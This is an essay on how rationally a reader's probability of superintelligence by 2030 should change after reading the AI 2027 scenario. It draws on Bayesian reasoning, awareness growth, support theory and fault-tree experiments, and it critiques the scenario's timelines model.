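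Computer simulations raise the same question. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain quantities and counts how often each result occurs. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that such a simulation yields knowledge only by inference from the assumptions built into it. The randomness adds no information about the world. *Why computer simulations are not inferences, and in what sense they are experiments* replies that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but that people don't use them or learn from them the way they do with arguments. On this view, simulations are "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of object.

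The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* can supply new observations. A player in the role of the president may do something that the organisers did not expect and could not have discovered by rereading their own assumptions. But this is an observation about the player, and it bears on a real president only if the two would behave alike, which is a further premise that needs support.

### A calculation the reader had not done

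Reasoning alone would justify the reader's change of mind in the following case. Before opening *AI 2027*, she believed that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs was growing fourfold a year, and that better algorithms were making each unit of computing power three times as effective each year. (These rates, and the probabilities below, are illustrative.) She had never combined the two rates, and had vaguely imagined roughly hundredfold growth over three years. Together they give twelvefold growth a year, or 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728-fold over three years.

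Suppose she also thought that superintelligence by 2030 had a 40% chance if this combined growth reached a thousandfold in three years, and a 5% chance if it did not. She had given thousandfold growth 1 chance in 7, and that is where her 10% came from:

(1/7 × 40%) + (6/7 × 5%) = 10%

A passage in the story prompts her to do the multiplication. She now sees that growth will pass a thousandfold as long as both rates hold. They might not, so she gives it 4 chances in 7:

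(4/7 × 40%) + (3/7 × 5%) = 25%

She changed her probability without learning anything new about AI. The story only prompted her to do the calculation, and a spreadsheet would have worked as well. But instead of accepting a 1,728-fold increase, she might find it so extreme that she doubts the rates, in which case her estimate would rise less.

Now compare a step in the story. In *AI 2027*, AI models become very good at programming, and by January 2027 Agent-2 has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. It is easy to read this as one more consequence of known trends. Suppose AI makes programming ten times faster, and programming takes up a share s of the time that research needs. If everything else takes as long as before, research speeds up by

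1 / (1 − s + s/10)

If programming takes half of research time and AI makes it ten times faster, research goes about 1.8 times faster. Even instant programming would only double the speed of research, because the experiments would take as long as before. For research to go three times faster, programming would have to take up about 74% of the time, or AI would have to speed up some of the other work, perhaps by choosing better experiments.

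One of these may well be true, and the forecast's published appendices give arguments for its assumptions. But a reader who takes the step because of the story alone has accepted a new premise about how research works, which the growth rates she already believed don't imply.

### Foreseeing that you will be more worried

Soon after Joe Carlsmith published his 5% estimate of existential catastrophe by 2070, it began to look wrong to him, for a reason that had little to do with new data. He explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that he had put the chance of the relevant AI systems at 65%, so his 5% implied a risk of only about 8% in a world that contained them. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

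Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance it will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be (80% × 50%) + (20% × 10%) = 42%. He points out that she can predict that her estimate will probably rise to 50% without violating conservation of expected evidence, because there is a smaller chance that it will fall a long way, to 10%.

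The mistake he worries about happens because GPT-6 seems remote. She guesses a 20% risk of catastrophe if the model turns out scary smart, instead of 50%, and arrives at 18% overall. Then the model appears, as capable as she had expected, and her estimate rises to 50%. She could lose money this way. Beforehand, she would agree that if the model turns out scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because she expects to value the ticket at $20. When the time comes, she thinks it is worth $50.

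A reader should give at most a 1 in x chance to her probability ever growing to x times its present value. If she is at 10%, for example, she should give at most a 40% chance to ever reaching 25%, which is 2.5 times as high. If she thinks the next famous scenario is more likely than that to bring her to 25%, she should raise her estimate now or plan to discount the scenario's effect.

Carlsmith calls it a judgement call whether to trust one's present estimate or the one that one expects to hold later. Someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on board, but she would be foolish to adopt that estimate in advance. For AI, Carlsmith tends to trust his later self, who will have "a lot more data". He compares his present self to a journalist who has the right casualty figure and his later self to a soldier who knows what a casualty is.

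The argument about data doesn't apply to reading a story. Someone who has used a powerful new model has information about the system, while someone who has read about Agent-3 knows no more about real AI than she did before. A reader who expects a scenario to frighten her is more like the nervous flyer.

Carlsmith's other reason for trusting a later reaction is that a vivid experience can make people use what they already know. He had talked to Siri and expected AI to improve, yet he had never imagined talking to a clever machine until one answered him in a human-sounding voice. A story might have corrected that just as well. But he also describes reading a paper about 25 AI agents in a small simulated town and feeling that he was more likely to be in a simulation himself. A friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming, and he had agreed. He takes that reaction as evidence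 against trusting his gut, because he had already been sure he would see something of the kind.

Worry can also grow predictably without any mistake. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. You will probably see no sign, in which case your estimate should rise to 10%. But that is a rise of only two points, and someone who jumps to 50% at that point must have been wrong either before or after. A sceptic who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless is in a similar position.

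This doesn't oblige anyone to keep an old estimate. Carlsmith thinks it is better to say "oops" and move to the right view at once than to pull a new estimate towards a bad old one to look consistent. People don't have a full plan for how they would respond to every future thought. If the reader reaches 25% after learning nothing surprising, the limit suggests that one of her two estimates was poor, but not which one.

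### Changes of mind with no observation behind them

Sometimes a reader finishes the book and sees things differently, but can't name any calculation or fact that changed her mind. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who devised radical probabilism, thought that such a change could be rational. In his best-known example, someone glances at a piece of cloth by candlelight. She may come away 70% sure that it is green without being certain of any statement that she could use as the observation in Bayes' theorem.

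Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) connects Jeffrey's view with logical induction. Demski still requires beliefs to obey the laws of probability at each moment, but drops the rule that every change must come from becoming certain of something. In logical induction, probabilities obey even those laws only approximately at any given time.

A betting argument still constrains a reader who changes her probability without new data, so she can't justifiably believe whatever a story makes her feel. Suppose she gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, but expects that after a weekend with a scenario she will, on average, give it 25%. A trader who knows this can buy a ticket from her for $10 that pays $100 if superintelligence arrives by 2030, and sell it back on Monday for an average of $25. She loses $15 on average, whether or not she can say what changed her mind. A much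 cleverer trader might foresee changes in her thinking that she can't, but no one could guard against that, so it is sensible to judge her only by what she could have foreseen herself.

Repeated swings are suspicious for the same reason. Carlsmith reports that his level of concern varies from day to day. Grace suggested to him that a person may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so different parts seem important at different times. A reader commenting on the essay calculates how rarely someone should expect to swing back and forth between the same two probabilities. The same reasoning applies to someone whose estimate is 25% whenever she has just read a scenario and 10% a few weeks later. The chance of rising from 10% to 25% should be at most 40%, and the chance of falling back at most 83%, so each round trip has at most a 1 in 3 chance. Five in a row should happen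 less than once in 200 times. If she can predict the swings, her estimate depends on what she has read recently, and she would do better to settle on one number that takes account of both moods.

### Tests for a revision based on reasoning

A reader can test whether an argument or the storytelling changed her estimate by restating the step that persuaded her in plain words, without names or scenes. For example, "Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027" becomes "a government that is behind in AI steals the leading model within weeks of its completion". If the plain version seems much less likely, she was probably responding to the storytelling. If it seems just as likely, she at least has a claim she can examine.

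She should also ask whether the same thinking could have lowered her estimate. The growth calculation could have, because with rates of 2.5 and 2 instead of 4 and 3, combined growth would have been only 125-fold over three years, and her estimate would have dropped towards 5%. By contrast, *AI 2027* includes an ending for each result of its committee vote, and she could not have learned from reading either how a real vote would go.

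A calculation that someone else has chosen for the reader needs more care, because writers can select calculations as well as facts. Another commenter under Carlsmith's essay recalls an argument from around 2018 to 2021 that rapid growth in the computing power used in training could not last. OpenAI had reported that this computing power was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the growth would have to slow, and an "AI winter" would follow unless human-level AI arrived first. The extrapolation was reasonable, but the reported doubling time was probably wrong. The commenter puts the actual figure at roughly six to ten months.

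So it matters whether she believed the premises beforehand, and on what grounds. She may misremember, since a persuasive story can leave people feeling that they had thought so all along. Writing down a few key beliefs before reading, such as how much of AI research is programming, is safer than relying on memory. If she wrote "half" and now accepts that faster programming alone will triple the pace of research, she has changed a premise because of the story, and she needs evidence or trustworthy testimony for the new one.

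Often reasoning justifies only part of a revision. If the reader looks again at the growth rates and decides that thousandfold growth has 2 chances in 7 instead of 4 in 7, her calculated probability rises from 10% to 15%. If she still feels that 25% is right, she has to find another reason for the remaining ten percentage points or lower her estimate to 15%.

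## Scenarios that reveal overlooked possibilities

A reader whose calculations support only 15% may have another reason for believing 25%. *AI 2027* may have shown her a route to superintelligence that she had never thought of. Suppose she had always pictured companies selling ever larger models to the public, and had never considered that a company might keep its best model to itself and use it to design the next one. That possibility would be new to many readers, though to few who follow AI closely. She now has one more possible future to consider, even though she hasn't learned a fact about AI or finished a calculation.

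### A possibility with no prior

Philosophers call this awareness growth. Bayes' theorem doesn't cover it, because a claim nobody has considered has no prior odds to multiply. Setting the missing prior to zero wouldn't help, since zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, says that orthodox Bayesianism "has no answer" to how someone should change her beliefs when she encounters a completely new possibility.

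In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson use a trip to the cinema to distinguish two kinds of awareness growth. You don't know what is showing tonight, but you assume the film will be in French or German and either a thriller or a comedy. If you then realise it could be a drama, you have added a possibility that your list left out, which they call expansion. If you realise instead that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, you have split each of your possibilities in two, which they call refinement.

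The best-known rule for both cases comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. It keeps the ratios between the old possibilities fixed. If A and B are incompatible, P is your probability before your awareness grows and P⁺ is your probability afterwards, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

If you thought tonight's film was twice as likely to be in German as in French, you should still think so after remembering that dramas exist. This seems sensible, since the existence of dramas has nothing to do with the film's language.

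Here is how the rule could work for the reader, with invented figures:

| Future | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is gradual, with no superintelligence by 2030 | 60% | 50% |
| Progress stalls | 30% | 25% |
| Ever larger models reach superintelligence by 2030 | 10% | 8.3% |
| AI researchers build superintelligence by 2030 | Not considered | 16.7% |

The first three futures keep their ratio of 6 to 3 to 1, and the two that end in superintelligence now add up to 25%. So reverse Bayesianism permits her change of mind. But it would also let her give the new route 1% or 90%, for a total of about 11% or 91%, because it restricts only the ratios among the old possibilities.

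The answer also depends on how she had divided up the future. Suppose she had sorted her futures by date, with 10% for superintelligence by 2030, 50% for some time from 2031 to 2050, and 40% for later or never. These categories already cover every possibility, so the new route only adds detail within them. If their ratios stay fixed, so do their probabilities, and she must stay at 10%. Steele and Stefánsson apply the rule only to "basic" statements, which are simple ones without words like "not" or "or", and they accept that a person's language determines which statements are basic. They don't consider this a problem, but here it determines whether her probability is 10% or 25%.

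### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson think the ratios should stay fixed only if the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This possibility, which you had never considered, makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship. The ratio has changed, and you don't seem to have been irrational.

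Their scientific example is special relativity. Physicists in the nineteenth century could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but they had never considered Einstein's theory. Considering it changed how likely each possible answer seemed.

Refinement can change the ratios too. Suppose you notice that dialogue can be easy or hard, and then remember that the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded. You now expect easy dialogue, which you associate with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy. A defender of the rule could say that you should have worked this out before, so you are only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most of the information but couldn't make the inference until you noticed that films differ in this way.

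The reader who sorted her futures by date could defend herself similarly. She already knew that a company was investing heavily in models that write code, but she may have thought it was trying to win customers. Once she realises that the same models could help build their successors, she may reasonably treat the investment as evidence for an earlier date.

In another defence of the rule, awareness grows first, with the ratios fixed, and an ordinary change of belief follows as a second step. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing prompts the second step. Roussos also proposes two stages, but his first is about how the list of possibilities changes. He argues that philosophers need a theory of this before they can say how to extend probabilities to the new list. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that a person whose awareness grows need not keep any of her old probabilities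 fixed. Their conclusion allows the reader to move to 25% but gives her no reason to choose it over 12%.

### Leaving room for "something else"

She could have prepared for a surprise by reserving some probability for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all. Suppose her original 10% was made up of 6% for ever larger models reaching superintelligence by 2030 and 4% for all the routes she hadn't thought of combined. *AI 2027* then describes one of those routes. If she gives it 3%, she should take that 3% from the catch-all, which leaves 1% there and keeps her total at 10%.

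If she keeps the 6% and leaves 1% for routes that are still unnamed, she would have to give the new route 18% to reach 25%. That is four and a half times everything she had set aside. It might be right, because she may have badly underestimated how much she had missed. But she would need a reason to think this route likely, such as evidence of how well AI models do research, and her not having thought of it before isn't one.

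Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all always makes sense, because defining "everything else" would seem to require a grasp of the whole range of possibilities, including those a person can't describe. They accept that people can have probabilities for rather vague claims, but not that rationality requires everyone to have a catch-all. The doubt seems less serious for a forecast about superintelligence, because the reader knows where the missing routes would lead and by when, even though she can't describe them.

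Deciding how large the catch-all should be is harder. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Grant and Quiggin that bases the size on a person's past experience of overlooking things. The reader could list the main AI developments of the past five years and count how many she had considered possible beforehand. If she had missed half of them, 4% is probably too low.

### The car that won't start

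People seem to underestimate the likelihood of possibilities missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees*, using a type of diagram that engineers use to break down a failure into its possible causes. Their diagram listed reasons why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details.

In one experiment, students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays each cause was responsible for. One group saw a tree diagram of causes with six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Another group saw the same tree with three of the named branches removed. Both groups were warned in the instructions that the named causes probably didn't cover everything.

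| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Pruned tree (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

If people with the pruned tree had noticed what was missing, they would have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", the sum of the last four figures in the first column. They put 14% there and spread the rest over the causes they were shown. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 22.7% under "all other problems" when it should have put 61.1%.

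Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Mechanics given the pruned tree put 21.5% under "all other problems", while the answers of those given the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability into the right category and students with the same pruned tree moved about 16%. But the comparison is rough because there were only 29 mechanics.

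Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three possible reasons for the mistake, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would be fairly sensible if an engineer drew the tree. A reader might likewise trust a former OpenAI researcher to have mentioned any other future worth worrying about, even though Kokotajlo and colleagues were telling one story and never claimed to list them all.

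*AI 2027* is a heavily pruned tree, since every future in which AI systems don't take over AI research falls under "all other problems". In a second experiment, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail. So the branches someone sees can affect her estimate of an event's total probability, as well as how she divides that probability among the branches.

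### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis A, compared with its alternative B, is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s stands for support, meaning how strong the evidence for a description seems. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which they call unpacking, tends to increase its support.

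Under this formula, a scenario can raise a reader's probability from 10% to 25% without any change in what she knows. Suppose "superintelligence by 2030" has a support of 1 and "no superintelligence by 2030" has a support of 9, so she judges the probability of superintelligence by 2030 to be 1/10. *AI 2027* unpacks the first description into spies, AI researchers and committee votes, which raises its support to 3 and her probability to 3/12, or 25%. If another document unpacked the alternative just as thoroughly and raised its support from 9 to 27, her probability would fall back to 3/30, or 10%.

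Experts show the effect too. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff from large international accounting firms judged how likely various events were for a client. Splitting one hypothesis into four that together covered the same possibilities more than doubled the likelihood they gave it.

In Tversky and Koehler's best-known figures, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Their estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) added up to 73%. They made the same error with unnatural causes. The last column below gives the actual shares, worked out from American death rates in Slovic and colleagues.

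| Cause of death | Estimate for the whole category | Sum of estimates for its parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Unpacking raised both estimates, even though the one for unnatural causes was already too high. This brought the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth and took the one for unnatural causes further away.

### Correcting neglect or inflating a guess

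A defender of the reader's move to 25% can say that her first estimate was the biased one. She had neglected a real route, and the scenario corrected this, much as seeing the full tree reminded people that ignition systems fail. Nick Tarleton made the same argument about the Istanbul forecasters. A critic can say that she would have raised her estimate for any future after reading a long description of it.

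Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found cases that fit each account. They described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the diagnoses it covered a total of 69%. The average probability for gastroenteritis was 31% among doctors with the short list and 16% among those with the long list.

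The longer list may have reminded some doctors of diseases they had overlooked, in which case the higher figure was a correction. But pain in that spot is the textbook sign of appendicitis, so it is hard to believe many had overlooked it. Redelmeier and colleagues allow for a second explanation, that naming a diagnosis draws attention to it even if the doctor had already thought of it.

Attention is a better explanation of their next result. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each for the probability of one outcome. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the probabilities added up to 164%. Doctors already know that a patient might live for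 another five years, so the question was unlikely to have reminded them of a possibility they had overlooked. The estimates were also higher than the published rates for all four outcomes, so at least in this case the added probability made them too high.

*Fault Trees* includes a result that also looks like inflation. According to its abstract, people gave a cause more importance when it appeared as two branches instead of one, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects. If the same is true of scenarios, presenting theft, a race with China and automated research as three separate reasons to expect fast progress could raise a reader's estimate more than describing just one of them at greater length.

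A reader who had never considered that AI models might do AI research has reason to adjust her estimate somewhat. If she had already given it 3%, and now gives it 15% because she has read about it at length, she is more like the doctors in Tel Aviv.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Companies pay consultants to lead them through several detailed futures because this is supposed to make them less overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this idea in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book mainly about how well experts predict political and economic events. He found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and willingly change their minds, predict better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. Econlib (2006) calls his chapter on scenarios a fascinating exception to this finding.

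The exercises concerned the futures of Canada, where Quebec might secede, and of Japan. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, another review of the book, explains that participants considered several alternative scenarios before making their own forecasts. This was meant to open their minds, and it did, but they found too many of the futures likely and gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Their forecasts became less accurate. Foxes with expertise in the country concerned were affected most.

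This complicates the usual advice to keep an open mind. A hedgehog, who reasons from one theory, can dismiss a scenario in which Canada breaks up because it contradicts that theory, but a fox who knows the country well can think of reasons it might happen, and then of reasons the next scenario might happen too. A reader who follows AI closely and is willing to be persuaded may therefore be more easily misled by a good scenario than a stubborn friend who knows less.

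Some of the lost accuracy may have been due to bad luck, since Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. But giving incompatible futures probabilities that add up to more than 100% was a mistake whatever the result, since at most one of them can happen.

### Every task and every occupation

Forecasts about AI can also change a great deal when the description changes. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labour,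 and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but it was 69 years later. The gap was even wider in the 2022 survey, where the dates were 2060 and 2164. AI has advanced a good deal since 2023, and neither date is a current forecast, but the wording would still matter unless newer answers were much closer together.

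Support theory suggests one explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, the second group considered particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. This unpacks the ways automation could still be incomplete, which should push the date back. Asking about "every task" doesn't bring such occupations to mind. There are other possible explanations, including that people read "task" as something small and self-contained. If unpacking is responsible, it made these researchers expect full automation later, whereas a scenario like *AI 2027* would make them expect it sooner.

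### Describing the alternatives equally

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with "everything else". A reader of *AI 2027* could write a page on each of several other futures. In one, AI models program very well but experiments still take months. In another, companies run short of money or electricity. In a third, governments step in after an accident. She should also include a catch-all for futures she hasn't described, and then give every future a probability.

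Suppose she gives 25% to the story's route, 45% to slow experiments, 30% to shortages, 15% to government action and 10% to something else. These add up to 125%, so at least one is too high. Dividing each by 1.25 brings the total to 100% and reduces the story's route to 20%. This is quick, but it assumes that she inflated every estimate by the same proportion. Comparing the futures in pairs would be better. For example, she could ask whether she really thinks the story's route is more than half as likely as slow experiments.

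She needs both parts of the check, because probabilities for only two options easily add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students for the chance that the heart-attack patient would survive his stay in hospital, and others for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%. A reader who gives superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 75% chance of not arriving by then also passes this test, even if the story has made the first figure too high and the second too low.

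Making estimates add up to 100% doesn't make them accurate either. In the causes-of-death figures, the parts add up to 126%. Scaling them down to 100% puts natural causes at 58%, the same as the students' initial estimate and still far below the actual 92%.

Equal detail is also partly a matter of choice. If she splits slow progress into ten versions and leaves fast progress as one, she will probably bias the result toward slow progress. As a safeguard, she can divide up the future in two separate ways, once by route and once by date, and compare the results. She can also count cases among 100 imagined futures, since Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking has less effect on frequencies than on probabilities. If she gets 20% for superintelligence by 2030 with one division and 11% with the other, nine percentage points depend on how she drew up her list.

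## Forecasting models that barely respond to their data

The reader could skip this exercise and use the forecasters' own numbers. *AI 2027* came with five technical appendices and the code for a simulation. These could be a firmer basis for a date than a story is, depending on how much of the simulation's answer comes from measurements and how much from assumptions the forecasters chose beforehand.

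### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the appendix on dates, estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder". Such a system would do the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and the company could run 30 copies per engineer with 5% of its computing power. In the story, a company first has one in March 2027.

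Lifland and Jurkovic's first method extrapolates METR's measurements of AI models' time horizons. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, and calculated when it would reach the level a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic put that level at a month and a half of work and Lifland at ten years. They added about four months for making the system fast and cheap, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release, and shortened the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research. They ran the calculation many times with different values, and both forecasters got a median arrival date in 2027.

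The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored AI research tasks. It estimates when AI systems will match the best humans on these tasks, then adds time for what the tasks leave out. Lifland added three months for learning to handle very large codebases and six months for learning to work without being told whether the results are right. His median was December 2028, and he trusted this method more than the first.

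Forecasters from the company FutureSearch used their own estimates in the second method. They allowed 11 months for large codebases and 18 for working without feedback, and their median was 2032. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, FutureSearch's account, adds roughly another year for political upheaval and for companies having setbacks or other priorities. Different judgements therefore moved the date by four or five years without any new measurement.

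One objection to the whole approach in *Comments on AI 2027* is that people are bad at listing the skills a job needs, so researchers discover more gaps once AI systems have closed the known ones. One reply there is that, with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that passing them would fall far short of superhuman coding. But the reply also accepts chess as a warning, since people once thought that playing it well would take general intelligence.

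### When each doubling is quicker than the last

The first method depends heavily on how the time horizon grows. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which the time horizon keeps doubling every 4.5 months, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

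The following illustration leaves out all the other adjustments. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for n superexponential doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

| Doublings | Growth in the time horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About a thousandfold | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | About a millionfold | 90 months | 40 months |
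| 30 | About a billionfold | 135 months | 43 months |
| Any number | Unlimited | No limit | Never more than 45 months |

Doubling a 15-minute time horizon ten times gives 256 hours, which is roughly Jurkovic's month and a half of work. If AI models had started out a million times worse, with a time horizon of under a millisecond, they would need about 20 more doublings. This would delay the superhuman coder by 90 months, or seven and a half years, under exponential growth and by about 14 months under superexponential growth.

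The target also makes little difference to the forecast dates. Lifland sets it at ten years of work, 80 times as long as Jurkovic's month and a half. That gap separates their dates by about 28 months under exponential growth, but by only 8 months under superexponential growth.

### From 15 milliseconds to 4 hours

Peter Johnson, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, ran the model's own code with starting time horizons of 15 milliseconds and 4 hours, a nearly millionfold difference. The forecast barely changed among the superexponential runs.

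Those runs are fewer than half of the total, but they largely determine the median. If all of Lifland's superexponential runs, 45% of the total, finish before any of the others, the median falls among the fastest ninth of the exponential runs, because only another 5% of the total is needed to reach halfway. Another commenter pointed out that, oddly, more uncertainty about the exponential doubling time would move the forecasters' median earlier, because the fastest exponential runs would get faster.

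Lifland at first disputed that the model was insensitive, because the medians in a wider test by Johnson ranged from 2027 to 2035. After seeing more of the results, he agreed that the model was probably wrong when the starting time horizon was very low. He would have thought steep superexponential growth much less likely with AI models that weak, but the code kept its probability the same.

In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that superexponential growth becomes more likely as the time horizon lengthens. This moved the first method's median five months later. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which Johnson had also prompted, moved it another 13 months. With some smaller changes, Lifland's median went from August 2027 to February 2029.

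The AI Futures Project gave a fuller answer in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argued that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI models already are, so anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later.

Twenty doublings earlier on the same curve, a single doubling takes about 37 months, and all 20 take about 27 years. A millionfold worse start would then add 27 years to the forecast instead of 14 months, so the shifted curve is even more sensitive to its starting point than exponential growth is. The answer is reasonable, but it relies on the user knowing to change two inputs together, which the original code didn't do automatically.

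Smaller errors in the data also have little effect under superexponential growth. If METR had overestimated the time horizon by a factor of two and everything else stayed the same, reaching Jurkovic's target would take only about 1.6 months longer. One criticism of the model was that it treated the 15 minutes as exact. The AI Futures Project replied that adding uncertainty there wouldn't change the result much. That is true, but partly because the assumed curve makes the result insensitive to such errors.

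### What justifies the curve

The critic was titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who published a long analysis of the model in June 2025. Titotal calculated the time horizon that the superexponential formula gives for 2030 and got a negative answer that included the square root of minus one. The formula reaches infinity after 45 months, around the end of 2028, and its results after that are meaningless. Titotal accepted that such a formula could still be a fair approximation for a few years, but wanted evidence for choosing it.

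One piece of evidence was that METR's time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and early 2025, compared with every seven months since 2019. Titotal replied that this might be a one-time change to a faster but steady pace. The AI Futures Project agrees that the speed-up is weak evidence. It also withdrew an argument that companies had started releasing models sooner after finishing them. Such a change would make progress look faster than it was, because older models would have reached their scores months earlier than the graph shows.

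That leaves two arguments that don't depend on the trend. The first is that an AI system better than people at every coding task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such a system exists, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR's researchers had made the same argument.

The second is that later doublings should come more easily because they depend on more general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, of which there are many kinds, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and correction of mistakes, which help with nearly every long task. Titotal doubted this for AI models because they learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than tutorials for short tasks. Titotal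 also noted that the curve would take models from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, too short a time to add much computing power or data.

Even if the first argument is right, it doesn't establish when growth will speed up. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Lifland why the curve should go to infinity in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland said the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was one of the method's two biggest limitations. He had tried to set it by estimating how hard various jumps were relative to each other, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve.

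Those estimates illustrate how much the forecast depends on the shape of the curve. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with a 7% reduction and after 15 months with a 30% reduction. Lifland also mentioned 1% as a possible value, in which case it would take more than 37 years. Nobody has measured this percentage at long time horizons.

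The original model used 10% in every superexponential run. When Lifland let the percentage vary in May 2025, the median moved by only a month, presumably because higher and lower values largely cancelled out. The range was still his own estimate, which makes the small shift less reassuring.

He told AXRP that his belief in eventual superexponential growth is "not really sensitive to the past data". He now puts the probability of such growth at about 90%. Holding a belief for conceptual reasons is not irrational, but readers should then weigh those reasons and not treat the graph of past results as support for them.

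### Running the model backwards

Titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched what had already happened. For 2022, it implied that AI tools had slowed research to about 0.6 times its normal speed. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

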